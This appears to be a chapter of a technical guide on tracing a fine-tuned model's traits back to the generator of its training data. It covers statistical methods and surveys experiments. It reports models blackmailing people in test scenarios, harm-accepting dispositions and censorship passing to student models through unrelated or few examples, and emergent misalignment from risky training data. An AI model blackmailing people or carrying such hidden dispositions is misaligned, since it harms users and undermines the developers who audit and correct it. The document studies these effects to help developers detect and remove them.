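The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped noise, which an occasional collapse violates. A permutation test doesn't need that assumption. The developer reassigns the students' labels in every possible way and counts how often the gap between groups is at least as large as the real one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this test to 15 models they had already trained. The six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while the nine that also received a second phase with other examples averaged 66.7. Fewer than one in a thousand reassignments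 produced a gap at least that large ($p = 0.0008$). However, the groups also differed in which version of the dataset they used. Reassigning labels only among models trained on the same version left 16 possible arrangements and gave $p = 0.125$, so the result is only suggestive.

Permutation tests also require a minimum number of runs. With three students in each group, there are only 20 possible arrangements, so even a perfect separation gives a two-sided $p$ of 0.10. With four in each group, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.03.

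### Pairing the runs

The developer can get more out of each run by training both students with the same seed, the same starting values and, as far as possible, the same order of examples. If a seed tends to raise the trait in both students, subtracting one from the other removes that shared part. When the two students' rates have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the average difference over $n$ pairs has variance

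$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

Without pairing, $\rho$ is zero. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and so halves the number of runs. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would then take about 6 pairs and the 3.2-point effect about 20, plus one or two more because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed in small samples.

In the example of the generator that agrees with false claims, suppose the developer runs the swap with reference B using five seeds.

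| Seed | Suspect's completions | B's completions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 9% | 4 |
| 2 | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| 3 | 11% | 4% | 7 |
| 4 | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| 5 | 13% | 8% | 5 |
| Mean | 14% | 8% | 6 |

The ten students show a difference of 6 points. Its 95% interval is 3.6 points either way if they are treated as unrelated, but 2.0 points either way if they are treated as five pairs. The correlation here is 0.8, which is optimistically high. A developer doesn't need to know the correlation in advance, because the spread of the values in the last column already reflects it.

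A swap is easy to pair because both students see the same prompts in the same order. Dropping examples shifts the later ones into different batches, unless the developer deletes each example from its batch without changing the others. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoRIF* to test a method that predicts the influence of single training examples. They chose 50 passages to remove, one at a time, from a training set of 1,024 Wikipedia passages. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small once on the full set and once without each chosen passage, making $50 \times (1 + 50) = 2{,}550$ runs. All runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and batches, except that the batch with the missing passage had seven examples instead of eight. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

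After averaging over the 50 seeds, the predictions had a mean correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, against 0.36 for an older method. The intervals around these figures account for the choice of test texts but not the choice of the 50 passages. Li and colleagues used only three paired seeds when they removed 128 to 58,146 passages from a much larger dataset. Removing a quarter of the data has a far larger effect than removing one passage, which is another reason to test a whole source at once.

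Using the same seed doesn't guarantee a high $\rho$. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more with its original seed, data and starting values. After identical safety training, the new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from different seeds did, even though the two new runs differed only in tiny irregularities of GPU arithmetic. Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so sibling students may stay more similar, but the developer should check this from the spread of the differences.

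### Estimating the noise from several arms

An audit of many sources offers another way to economize. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, studied experiments that retrain a model on many random halves of a dataset. They define the noise-to-signal ratio as

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2},$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance between seeds on the same training set, and $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance between training sets after averaging out the seeds. A value of 1 means that changing the seed matters as much as changing the data.

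The ratio $\lambda$ was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch on the CIFAR-10 dataset, 0.19 for the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With one run per training set, even perfect predictions of the data's effect would correlate with the measured results at only $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$, which is 0.48 for the image classifier, 0.92 for BERT and 0.85 for GPT-2. This suggests that fine-tuning can be much less noisy than training from scratch, but the evidence covers only three tasks. It also concerns a model's scores on individual test items, not the rate of a trait.

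Averaging over $R$ seeds reduces the noise but does not remove it. The averages for the different training sets have variance $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. Vary and colleagues therefore estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ from the disagreement between seeds on each training set, average this over all the sets, and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the variance of the averages. Two seeds per set can be enough, because the many sets together give a good estimate of the noise. On their three tasks, this method reproduced the standard five-seed score just as accurately with between a fifth and a half of the retraining.

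Suppose a developer compares ten generators by training two students on each one's completions. The ten averages have a variance of 9, and the variance between seeds is 8 on average. The corrected variance between generators is $9 - 8/2 = 5$, so the generators' true effects have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points instead of the apparent 3. If the noise is similar for all ten generators, the ten pairs also give a much more precise estimate of $\sigma$ for planning. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, compared with 0.5 to 6.3 times for three runs of one student.

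The correction shows how much of the overall spread is noise, but not which generator's students did well by chance. A claim about a particular generator therefore still needs enough runs with that generator.

If the developer reuses the same seeds for every generator, part of each seed's effect is the same for all the generators and cancels when the developer compares them. Vary and colleagues reused seeds this way in their GPT-2 experiment, so they subtracted each seed's average before estimating the noise.

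### Placebo comparisons

The developer can also measure the noise by comparing two students that both lack the suspect data. For a swap, reference A answers the suspect prompts twice, sampling anew each time. The developer trains one student on each set of answers and treats one student as if it had been trained on the suspect's data. The expected difference is zero, so any gap comes from sampling the text, training the students, or testing and grading them. If one of four such placebo comparisons gives a gap of 5 points, a gap of 6 points in the real comparison is not convincing.

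A placebo should match the real comparison in every other respect, including the number of seeds and whether they are paired. Comparing unpaired placebos with a paired experiment would exaggerate the noise. Placebos that change only the seed could understate it, because the real comparison also changes the text.

A large effect is clear without a statistical test. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 to change its preference for certain grammatical constructions. Across five seeds, the preference shifted by 0.66 to 0.84 in the condition meant to strengthen it and by −0.02 to 0.06 in the control condition.

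A placebo can also isolate the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the prompts in their training data, then fine-tuned the model on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than models trained on the original answers, so most of the damage came from the content or format of those answers. But by the end of training, it was still slightly more harmful than the starting model.

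Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used a placebo in an experiment related to subliminal learning. Their training data had no generator and consisted of prompts asking for number lists, with completions drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999. They first trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on all the numbers. They then estimated how strongly training on each number pushed the model towards naming a chosen animal as its favourite, and trained new students from the original model with some numbers excluded from learning.

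The original model named the elephant 17% of the time. Excluding the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised this to 80%, and excluding those that pushed hardest towards elephants lowered it to nearly zero. Excluding random numbers left the rate between 18% and 21%, so the effect depended on which numbers were excluded, not just on there being fewer of them. Each rate is an average of five seeds.

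The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same training recipe. Their ranking also depended on the stage of training. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers using the original model instead of the one already trained on them, excluding the anti-elephant numbers raised the rate only to about 25–28%. They call the work preliminary and are unsure why the method works. Still, the results give developers a reason to distrust a list of examples blamed for a trait if it comes from a single run. Before deleting those examples, a developer should check that they also matter under other seeds.

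### Testing many traits

An audit usually tests more than one trait. If the suspect data has no effect and the developer tests 200 traits at the 5% level, about ten will look significant by chance. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a project that fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 behavioural tendencies and measured the effect on all 24. That makes $2 \times 24 \times 24 = 1{,}152$ effects, of which about 58 would pass a 5% test even if none were real.

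The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 traits, each must reach $p < 0.00025$, which raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ from 1.96 to 3.66. At the noise level of the Greek study, a 6.3-point effect would then need 24 runs per arm instead of 11. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05k/200$, where $k$ is its position in the list, and counts every result up to that point as significant. This aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported, which is more suitable for choosing traits to investigate further than for drawing final conclusions.

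False positives also tend to occur together. Each student answers all 200 tests, so an unusual training run can shift many traits at once, as the low-scoring Greek run did with logic and answer format. Ten false positives is only the average. One audit may produce two and another forty, and the forty may look like a coherent change of character. To allow for this, the developer can use a permutation test, which repeatedly reassigns whole students between the two groups and records the largest standardized difference across all traits each time. The developer then accepts a difference between the original groups only if it exceeds nearly all of those maxima.

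The number of tests also grows when a developer tries several graders, saved versions of the student or prompt wordings, and reports the most striking result. It helps to choose the main traits and the analysis before training, and to treat everything else as exploratory.

Exploratory findings then need to be confirmed with new training runs. If ten traits pass by chance and the developer retests them at the 5% level on newly trained students, an average of 0.5 false findings will survive, or 0.25 if the difference must also go in the same direction as before. Testing the original students on new prompts is not enough, because any differences that arose by chance in their training would still be there.

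## What have such comparisons traced to a generator?

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have traced several traits to a generator: doubting the date, a willingness to blackmail, the name a model uses for itself, and a readiness to accept harm to people. There is less evidence on refusals and political censorship, and it is more mixed. Few published comparisons repeat their training runs often enough to show whether a difference of a few points is real, but some of the differences are much larger.

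### Gemini's habits on Olmo's prompts

In June 2026, Google DeepMind described the most informative of these experiments. The team had already traced most of Gemini's safety properties to pretraining and SFT by showing that versions without later training scored much like the finished models. They wanted to know why deleting bad examples from the SFT data so often fails to remove a trait.

It chose three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT and Olmo 3 does not:

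- date confusion. The score is the share of answers expressing doubt about the date when the model summarizes documents dated 2026, over 800 prompts;
- blackmail. The score is the share of runs in which the model blackmails someone;
- negative emotion. The tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a grader rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

Gemini and Olmo differ in their pretrained models, their SFT prompts and their completions, and any of these could explain a trait. The swap comparison held the first two constant. Each student started from the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash and trained on the same 10,000 Olmo prompts. The completions came from Gemini 3.1 Pro or from one of three references (Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 and the original Olmo data).

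Date confusion and blackmail varied with the model that generated the training data. Both persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's completions, but not in the one trained on the Olmo completions. The Kimi and GLM students fitted the same pattern. The Olmo-trained student noticed the opportunity to blackmail slightly less often than the others, and was the least likely to act on it when it did.

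Negative emotion fell when the team replaced Gemini's own SFT prompts with Olmo's, and then stayed about the same whichever model wrote the completions, so the comparison did not trace it to the generator. The pretrained model also seems to matter, because Olmo's scored lower than Gemini's after training on Olmo data. The team isn't sure what in Gemini's own SFT data produces the emotion. Some of its prompts may provoke frustrated completions that no Olmo prompt would. If so, swapping generators on another model's prompts can miss a trait that a generator does pass on through other prompts.

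In the dose-response curves, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the completions. Blackmail was noisier and took fewer Gemini completions to appear. Neither trait seemed to come from just a few decisive examples.

### Swapping a few hundred completions

To find out which completions mattered most, the team guessed which features might be responsible and had an AI grader pick out the prompts where either model's completion showed them. The grader found 734 prompts where a completion mentioned a date, 540 with roleplay, 210 with a refusal, and 2,327 where a completion mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. A fifth group was 89 refusals from WildGuardMix, a collection within the Olmo data. For most groups the team trained four students, two mainly on Olmo completions and two mainly on Gemini's. In each pair, one student got the other model's completions for the group's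 prompts, and one was trained without those prompts.

Using Gemini's completions for only the 734 date prompts produced date confusion in a student otherwise trained on Olmo's completions. Using Olmo's completions for those prompts removed date confusion from a student otherwise trained on Gemini's. Swapping the completions for the 540 roleplay prompts had the same effects on blackmail. However, dropping either group of prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

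The decomposition of the drop effect helps to explain this. Let $S$ be Gemini's completions for the 734 date prompts, $D$ its other 9,266 completions, and $S_r$ the Olmo completions for the date prompts. The experiment found that

$$B(D \cup S) - B(D) \approx 0,$$

while $B(D \cup S) - B(D \cup S_r)$ was large. It follows that $B(D) - B(D \cup S_r)$ was large too. In other words, the other 9,266 Gemini completions were enough to cause date confusion by themselves, and the Olmo completions suppressed it. The date prompts are therefore a good place to correct the trait, but not its only source. A developer who wanted to remove it would do better to have another model answer those prompts than to delete them.

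The team's explanation for blackmail is that Gemini tends to roleplay, and that a student that learns this habit plays the blackmailer when the scenario includes that role. The evidence is less specific than for date confusion, because almost every group of prompts affected blackmail. Even the 89 WildGuardMix completions, less than 1% of the data, increased it. For date confusion, only the date prompts had more effect than the team would have expected.

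### Which explanations survive

The team started with seven explanations for why filtering fails.

| Explanation | What it claims | After the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Instances too mild for a filter to catch teach the student the full trait | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated text passes on the trait because generator and student share a starting model | Less likely, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights |
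| Persona from pretraining | The student recognizes itself as Gemini and adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Less likely in its simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from SFT data | The student becomes the kind of assistant that would have written all the completions | Still possible, and the smooth mixing curves slightly favour it |
| Gaps in the prompts | The SFT prompts leave the behaviour open, so the student falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
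| Bad prompts | Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail, which Olmo completions removed |

The two best remaining explanations are that the model learns the trait from mild examples and that it infers a persona from the SFT data. They are hard to tell apart because, under either one, the trait would persist after a developer removes the obvious examples. The team does not claim to know which is right.

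The experiment has other limits. Google DeepMind published it as an informal update with preliminary results. AI graders scored the traits and chose the groups of prompts. The team does not report repeating runs with different seeds, which matters most for blackmail, where the mixing curve was visibly noisy. Doubting the date may also be less peculiar to Gemini than it seems. A reader of the post who quickly tested a few open models found that Google's Gemma models did so too, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen. The main finding still looks solid, since the results agreed across three reference generators.

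### The name a model gives itself

A model's answer when asked who made it is an easier trait to trace. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, Ziqian Zhong had several GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models answer the same everyday questions, taken from a dataset whose human-written answers served as the reference. Zhong removed examples that mentioned AI or its developers, then fine-tuned open models on 1,000 answers from each generator. Each fine-tuned model answered 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

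The pretrained OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of answers before any fine-tuning, and in 70.5% after learning from GPT-4o. The student trained on human answers called itself GPT 45.5% of the time, so about 20 points of the 45-point rise came from fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers, and the other 25 came from GPT-4o. Without that second student, a developer might attribute the whole rise to GPT-4o. The effect of Claude was clearer. The student trained on human answers called itself Claude 2.8% of the time, compared with 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 54.0% after training on Claude Sonnet 5's.

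Zhong proposes that the student learned during pretraining to recognize Claude's style and to associate it with a writer that calls itself Claude. Fine-tuning on text in that style then leads the student to use the name. Several results fit this explanation. The effect was larger in models with more recent pretraining data, which contains more AI-written text, and the old Pythia model didn't show it. Students also tended to name older, better-known members of the generator's family instead of the model that had taught them. Subliminal learning from number lists usually requires the student and generator to share a starting model, but here the student only needs to have been trained on text about the generator.

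This also means the test can miss a generator. Answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 changed OLMo's identity very little. The OLMo-3 pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, so the student may not have learned DeepSeek's style well enough to recognize it. Models that had already been instruction-trained gave uneven results, probably because some developers train their models firmly to give the right name.

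To test whether style or content passed on the name, Zhong had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in a "caveman" style with no formatting. This removed nearly all the effect in two of the three students. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its original 66 points. Style therefore seems to matter most, although such a drastic rewrite also simplifies the content and introduces a second model's habits.

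Other researchers followed this up by separating the model that wrote an answer from the model it was imitating. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another, either by name or from three anonymous examples, and trained three student models on the results. The imitation partly worked. As measured by a classifier that could usually tell the generators apart, the generators' answers moved an average of 14 points towards the imitated model, and the students' own writing moved 11. But the students hardly ever took the imitated model's name, which became only 0.3 points more common. They named the true writer's family about 18 points more often than students trained on human answers did.

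So a student can learn to write more like Claude and still identify itself as Gemini. The two experiments are compatible if imitation leaves traces of the true generator that a caveman rewrite removes, but nobody has identified those traces. The 18-point figure also needs careful interpretation, because training on human answers made students less likely to give their original name. This lowers the baseline whenever that name is also the generator's, as when GPT-OSS learns from GPT-4o. Most of these results, and all of Zhong's, come from one seed per setup.

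### Accepting harm, and refusing requests

Tang and Yen provide the best evidence that a hidden disposition can pass between unrelated model families. They used just 22 short scenarios to create the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions of Qwen3-32B, then had both versions answer reasoning and knowledge questions unrelated to safety. In all three student families (Qwen2.5, Ministral and Granite), models trained on the harm-accepting version's answers avoided harm least, those trained on the harm-avoiding version's answers avoided it most, and those trained on the unmodified model's answers fell in between.

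The effect was much weaker when Tang and Yen built the generators from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The Ministral student still showed the full ordering, but with smaller gaps. The Qwen2.5 student showed part of it, and the Granite student hardly differed between generators. Tang and Yen did not find out why. A developer therefore cannot assume that a trait that passed between one pair of models will pass between another.

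To compare such results, it helps to know how much of the generator's change the student picked up. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) proposes a ratio for this. In that study, the researchers made chat models less inclined to refuse by shifting their internal activity, and trained students on their answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. In the notation used here, the ratio is

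$$\tau = \frac{B(S) - B(S_r)}{G(\text{suspect}) - G(\text{reference})},$$

where $G$ is the generator's own rate of the behaviour. A value of 0 means that nothing passed on, and 1 means that the student changed as much as the generator.

The formula gives surprising values for Tang and Yen's Qwen2.5-7B students. The unmodified generator avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. That is a fall of 25.7 points, while the harm-accepting version's student scored 14.6 points below the unmodified generator's student, so $\tau$ is about 0.6. The harm-avoiding version scored only 5.7 points above the unmodified generator, but its student scored 13.2 points above the unmodified generator's student, so $\tau$ is about 2.3. The second value is unreliable because its denominator is small. Still, as with Gemini, the generator's own score poorly predicts how much its students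 change.

Tang and Yen also tested whether students refused openly harmful requests, and found no consistent differences between generators. This is weak evidence about whether students inherit refusals, because the generators themselves barely differed. The unmodified, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions complied with 4.5%, 5.5% and 5.0% of requests in the HarmBench test. The result does show that refusal tests can miss a large change in how a model weighs human safety against its task.

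The disposition passed to students even in an experiment where the generator wrote no text. The students answered the questions themselves, and the generator only scored each word by how likely it would have been to produce it. The Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 28.4% of the time with the harm-accepting scorer and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. That 7-point gap is smaller than the 28-point gap from training on the generator's written answers, but an auditor who searched the training data for the generator's text would find none.

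Later preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, reduced the difference without removing it. When Tang and Yen gave this training to two pairs of students, the gap between the student of the unmodified version and the student of the harm-accepting version shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. So how much of an inherited trait users see can depend on what the developer does after SFT.

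There are few other controlled comparisons of inherited refusals. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports one, in which students trained on sampled text mostly fail to inherit refusals that need a trigger.

### Political censorship

Censorship has attracted the most public attention because many developers train on the output of Chinese models. The few controlled experiments that exist suggest that a student model readily learns censorship from censored answers but does not easily pick it up from unrelated text.

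Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek R1 censors and that other models do not treat as harmful. R1 usually responds to them with a stock statement praising Chinese policy, and occasionally refuses. The team then tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 samples from R1, and found that they censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the team selected prompts that R1 censored, but the smaller models clearly inherited very little of its censorship.

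To test whether a student model could learn censorship from its training data, the team fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples, either alone or with a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. This is a drop comparison in which the suspect source supplies very little of the data. After training with ten censored answers, about 1% of the data, the student gave censored answers to 82.0% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With thirty, the rate rose to 95.5%. When the team replaced the stock statements with one fixed refusal, ten examples produced a rate of 98.5%.

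Students also censored political topics other than Taiwan more often, and became more likely to answer science questions without first reasoning about them. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed these changes. With thirty censored examples, the score on a mathematics test fell from 84.6% to 81.2%, while the score on a difficult science test rose from 41.9% to 43.4%. Since so few examples have such a strong effect, the low censorship rates in DeepSeek's own students suggest that their training data contained hardly any censored answers on these topics. Naseh and colleagues could not confirm this, and think the data may have contained a few.

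The source of such text can be a government rather than a model. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news examples scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

The company CTGT tested whether censorship could also pass through text on another subject. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance problems to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with no China-related material in the training data. It then wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a topic sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. The pairing separates censorship of Chinese topics from a general reluctance to discuss painful history. Models from four companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with human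 raters' scores on a sample of 96.

On the core political questions, DeepSeek's own answers showed a 45-point gap between the Chinese and the matched topics. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, reports that every student was within 1 point of its starting model. CTGT also trained GPT-OSS-120B with that model as its own teacher, which makes it a good reference generator.

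Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* presented this as evidence against the US government's fear that Chinese models will spread Chinese political ideas. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, giving companies some evidence that using a Chinese model to teach financial calculations is safe in one respect. The generator and student came from different model families, which made subliminal transfer unlikely from the start. Several readers objected that the subject was finance. The training method also limited DeepSeek's influence, because the student learned only from short corrections at the points where it had gone wrong. The founder fairly replied to critics that the result was expected but still worth measuring. His company plans to test a student from a Chinese family next.

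Zhong ran a small test in the other direction. An instruction-trained Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time after learning from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 4.0% after learning from human answers. But it did not adopt Claude's positions along with its name when asked 20 sensitive questions about China. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers to that question, whereas Claude called the island's status complex and contested.

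None of these experiments covers the case that probably matters most to developers, in which a Chinese model writes a large amount of general conversation and a filter removes the openly political answers. The DeepSeek R1 completions in the Olmo 3 data are an example. Ten censored answers strongly affected the Taiwan result, so the effect here would depend heavily on how many such answers the filter missed.

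### One generator or several

Most training sets have more than one generator. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested whether the number of generators affects the student. The study used Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 prompts with human-written answers. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the human answers, on answers from a single Llama-3.1 model, or on answers split among four models from different families, including Llama. For the larger student, they also varied the size of the generators.

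One trait measured was self-preference, the tendency of a model acting as a judge to favour its own summaries over those of others. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.258 before fine-tuning, 0.193 after training on one generator's output, 0.159 after training on output from four, and −0.013 after training on human answers. The range of the students' writing followed a similar order. The original model found the single-generator student's answers slightly more predictable than its own, the four-generator student's less predictable, and the human-trained student's by far the least predictable.

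The safety results were less consistent. Schaffelder and Gatt sent the models harmful requests wrapped in text designed to defeat their safeguards, and counted the answers that were both harmful and well written. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the single-generator student produced 36.3% of these answers, compared with the 25% expected if the four versions had produced equal shares. For the 70-billion-parameter student, using several generators became riskier as the generators grew larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest, but did not test, that large models differ in their safety behavior and that mixing them gives the student conflicting signals.

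The design cannot show that the number of generators caused any of these differences. Because the students and the single generator were all Llamas, going from one generator to four also replaced much of the text from the student's own model family with text from other families. Training separate students only on Qwen's answers, only on Gemma's and so on would have distinguished the two effects. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot isolate diversity, and treat the results as evidence that the make-up of the data matters. Llama-3.1-70B, which graded the harmful answers, was also a student and a generator.

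In an audit, dropping one generator from a mixture changes the proportions of all the others. If a trait appears only when two generators' examples conflict, removing either generator could make the trait disappear, and the developer might blame whichever was removed first.

### Does an example's origin show its influence?

Bouadi and colleagues tested whether a developer who knows exactly how each training example was made can skip the retraining and blame the examples with a suspicious origin. They used their own models for tables of data. A program generated the training tasks and recorded how it built each one. Some tasks, for instance, contained a planted shortcut, a misleading clue that a model can learn to rely on.

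The team compared methods for finding the tasks behind a model's reliance on shortcuts. Influence functions did better than a method called TracIn in a retraining test, although TracIn's top-ranked tasks included more with planted shortcuts. Such tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole set, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. For the retraining test, the team removed the shortcut tasks that each method ranked highest and compared the resulting classification score with the score after removing the same number of random shortcut tasks. The difference was 0.030 for influence functions and 0.023 for TracIn.

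The method that was better at finding tasks with the suspicious label was therefore worse at finding the tasks that affected the student. Two examples from the same source can affect a student very differently, and you can't tell from the label alone what effect each will have.

The experiment also gives modest support for judging sources as a whole. When the team repeated the influence-function analysis with different seeds and saved versions of the model, the rankings of individual tasks had an average correlation of 0.85. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the team added up the scores of tasks that the program had built in the same way. These figures may not carry over to language models, because the experiment used small models that predict from tables and measured classification performance rather than anything like a preference or a refusal.

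## If the two students behave alike, is the generator cleared?

Finding no difference between two sibling students supports keeping the suspect data only if the comparison was precise enough to detect a harmful effect. Even a precise comparison doesn't clear the generator, because the starting model may already have had the harmful trait, other training data may also supply it, or the suspect data may act only in combination with data that the tested mixture lacked.

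### How much a null result rules out

In the earlier example, refusal rates had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, so the 95% interval on the difference between two single runs extended almost 9 points either way. If the student trained on the suspect data refuses 12% of questions and its sibling refuses 11%, the suspect data could still be raising refusals by nearly 10 points.

To clear a generator, the developer should decide in advance on the largest increase they would tolerate, $\delta$, and then check that the 95% upper limit on the effect lies below it. If the data truly has no effect, this takes about

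$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each student. The 1.645 replaces the earlier 1.96 because only increases matter here. With $\sigma$ and $\delta$ both at 3 points, the developer needs 18 runs per student.

The developer also needs evidence that the experiment can find a bad source when there is one. The developer can get this evidence from a positive control, by adding data known to cause a trait and checking that removing that data changes the student.

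### The Olmo 3 filtering study

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove behaviours from a student by deleting the training examples that seemed responsible. They used LoRA to train the pre-SFT version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the Olmo 3 SFT data. They then picked seven behaviours that seemed to arise in SFT: using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. A grader model scored answers to 100 questions for each behaviour.

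For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked all 25,000 examples by several attribution methods. In one, a language model rated each example on how much it might encourage the behaviour. In another, a probe (a simple classifier) looked for signs of the behaviour in the model's internal activity. A third method measured how training had shifted that activity, and a fourth, EKFAC, estimated influence from gradients. Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% of examples, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained from the same starting model. For comparison, they also trained students after removing an equal number of randomly chosen examples.

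Deleting examples clearly affected only refusal. For the other behaviours, deleting the top 10% generally worked no better than deleting examples at random, and deleting 25% gained little. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet the student validated feelings just as often after the top 10% were deleted. For the both-sides answers, Rosser and Lee also removed more and more examples, either in the language model's order or at random, and the behaviour declined at the same pace either way.

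When the probe chose which examples to delete, the student cited ethical frameworks much less, but it had also barely learned to act as an assistant. It scored like the starting model on the other behaviours as well. A developer who tested only for citing ethical frameworks would have wrongly credited the filter with a drop that came from failed training.

### The positive control

Rosser and Lee tested whether their methods could find a responsible source by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it selected and retrained.

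| Removal method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EKFAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Shift in activity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

Removing the known source, as a developer does in a drop comparison, eliminated the misaligned answers. Random removal took out half the risky examples but lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only a quarter, so half of a bad source can cause most of the misalignment. EKFAC found more of the risky examples than the activity method did but left twice as much misalignment, so the number removed wasn't all that mattered.

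The control makes it harder to blame the Olmo result on broken methods, but its task was easier. The risky advice was narrow and easy to recognize, and the removal took out half the dataset, compared with at most a quarter for Olmo. The rankings might still have missed the right Olmo examples. Yu and colleagues found that the evidence for a fact is usually in a small part of a document, and that standard methods lose it by averaging over the whole text. The probe also averaged over each example, so it may have lost evidence in the same way.

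Rosser and Lee avoided this problem in a further experiment that involved no ranking. They trained new students on only the coding problems, or only the reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours came back, although the students used less bold type and validated feelings less often. Refusal did not rise. When Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal, the coding student began to refuse. Refusal therefore passed the test in both directions, since removing the examples reduced it and adding them restored it.

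### Traits the starting model already had

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours that stayed. SFT may teach them through faint signals spread over nearly all the data, so no small part of the data is responsible. Or the starting model may already have learned an assistant character with these habits, which almost any SFT data will bring out. They favour the second explanation for most of the behaviours, but call the evidence preliminary.

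Olmo 3's earlier training makes this plausible. In midtraining, the stage between pretraining and SFT, its developers trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected text. According to *Olmo 3*, this text included 1.87 billion tokens of QwQ's reasoning, 0.25 billion of Gemini's, and 1.1 billion from the SFT data of the earlier Tülu 3 project. About 8% of the mix was synthetic reasoning. The Olmo team added such text to prepare the model for later training.

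Rosser and Lee tested the second explanation by helping the starting model to act like an assistant. Only 14.5% of its answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 49% of their student's, so some of the difference came from its failure to answer properly. When they began its reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only the usable answers, its behaviour moved towards the student's, and for some behaviours the gap disappeared. The two models still differed in their use of bold type, validation of feelings and refusals.

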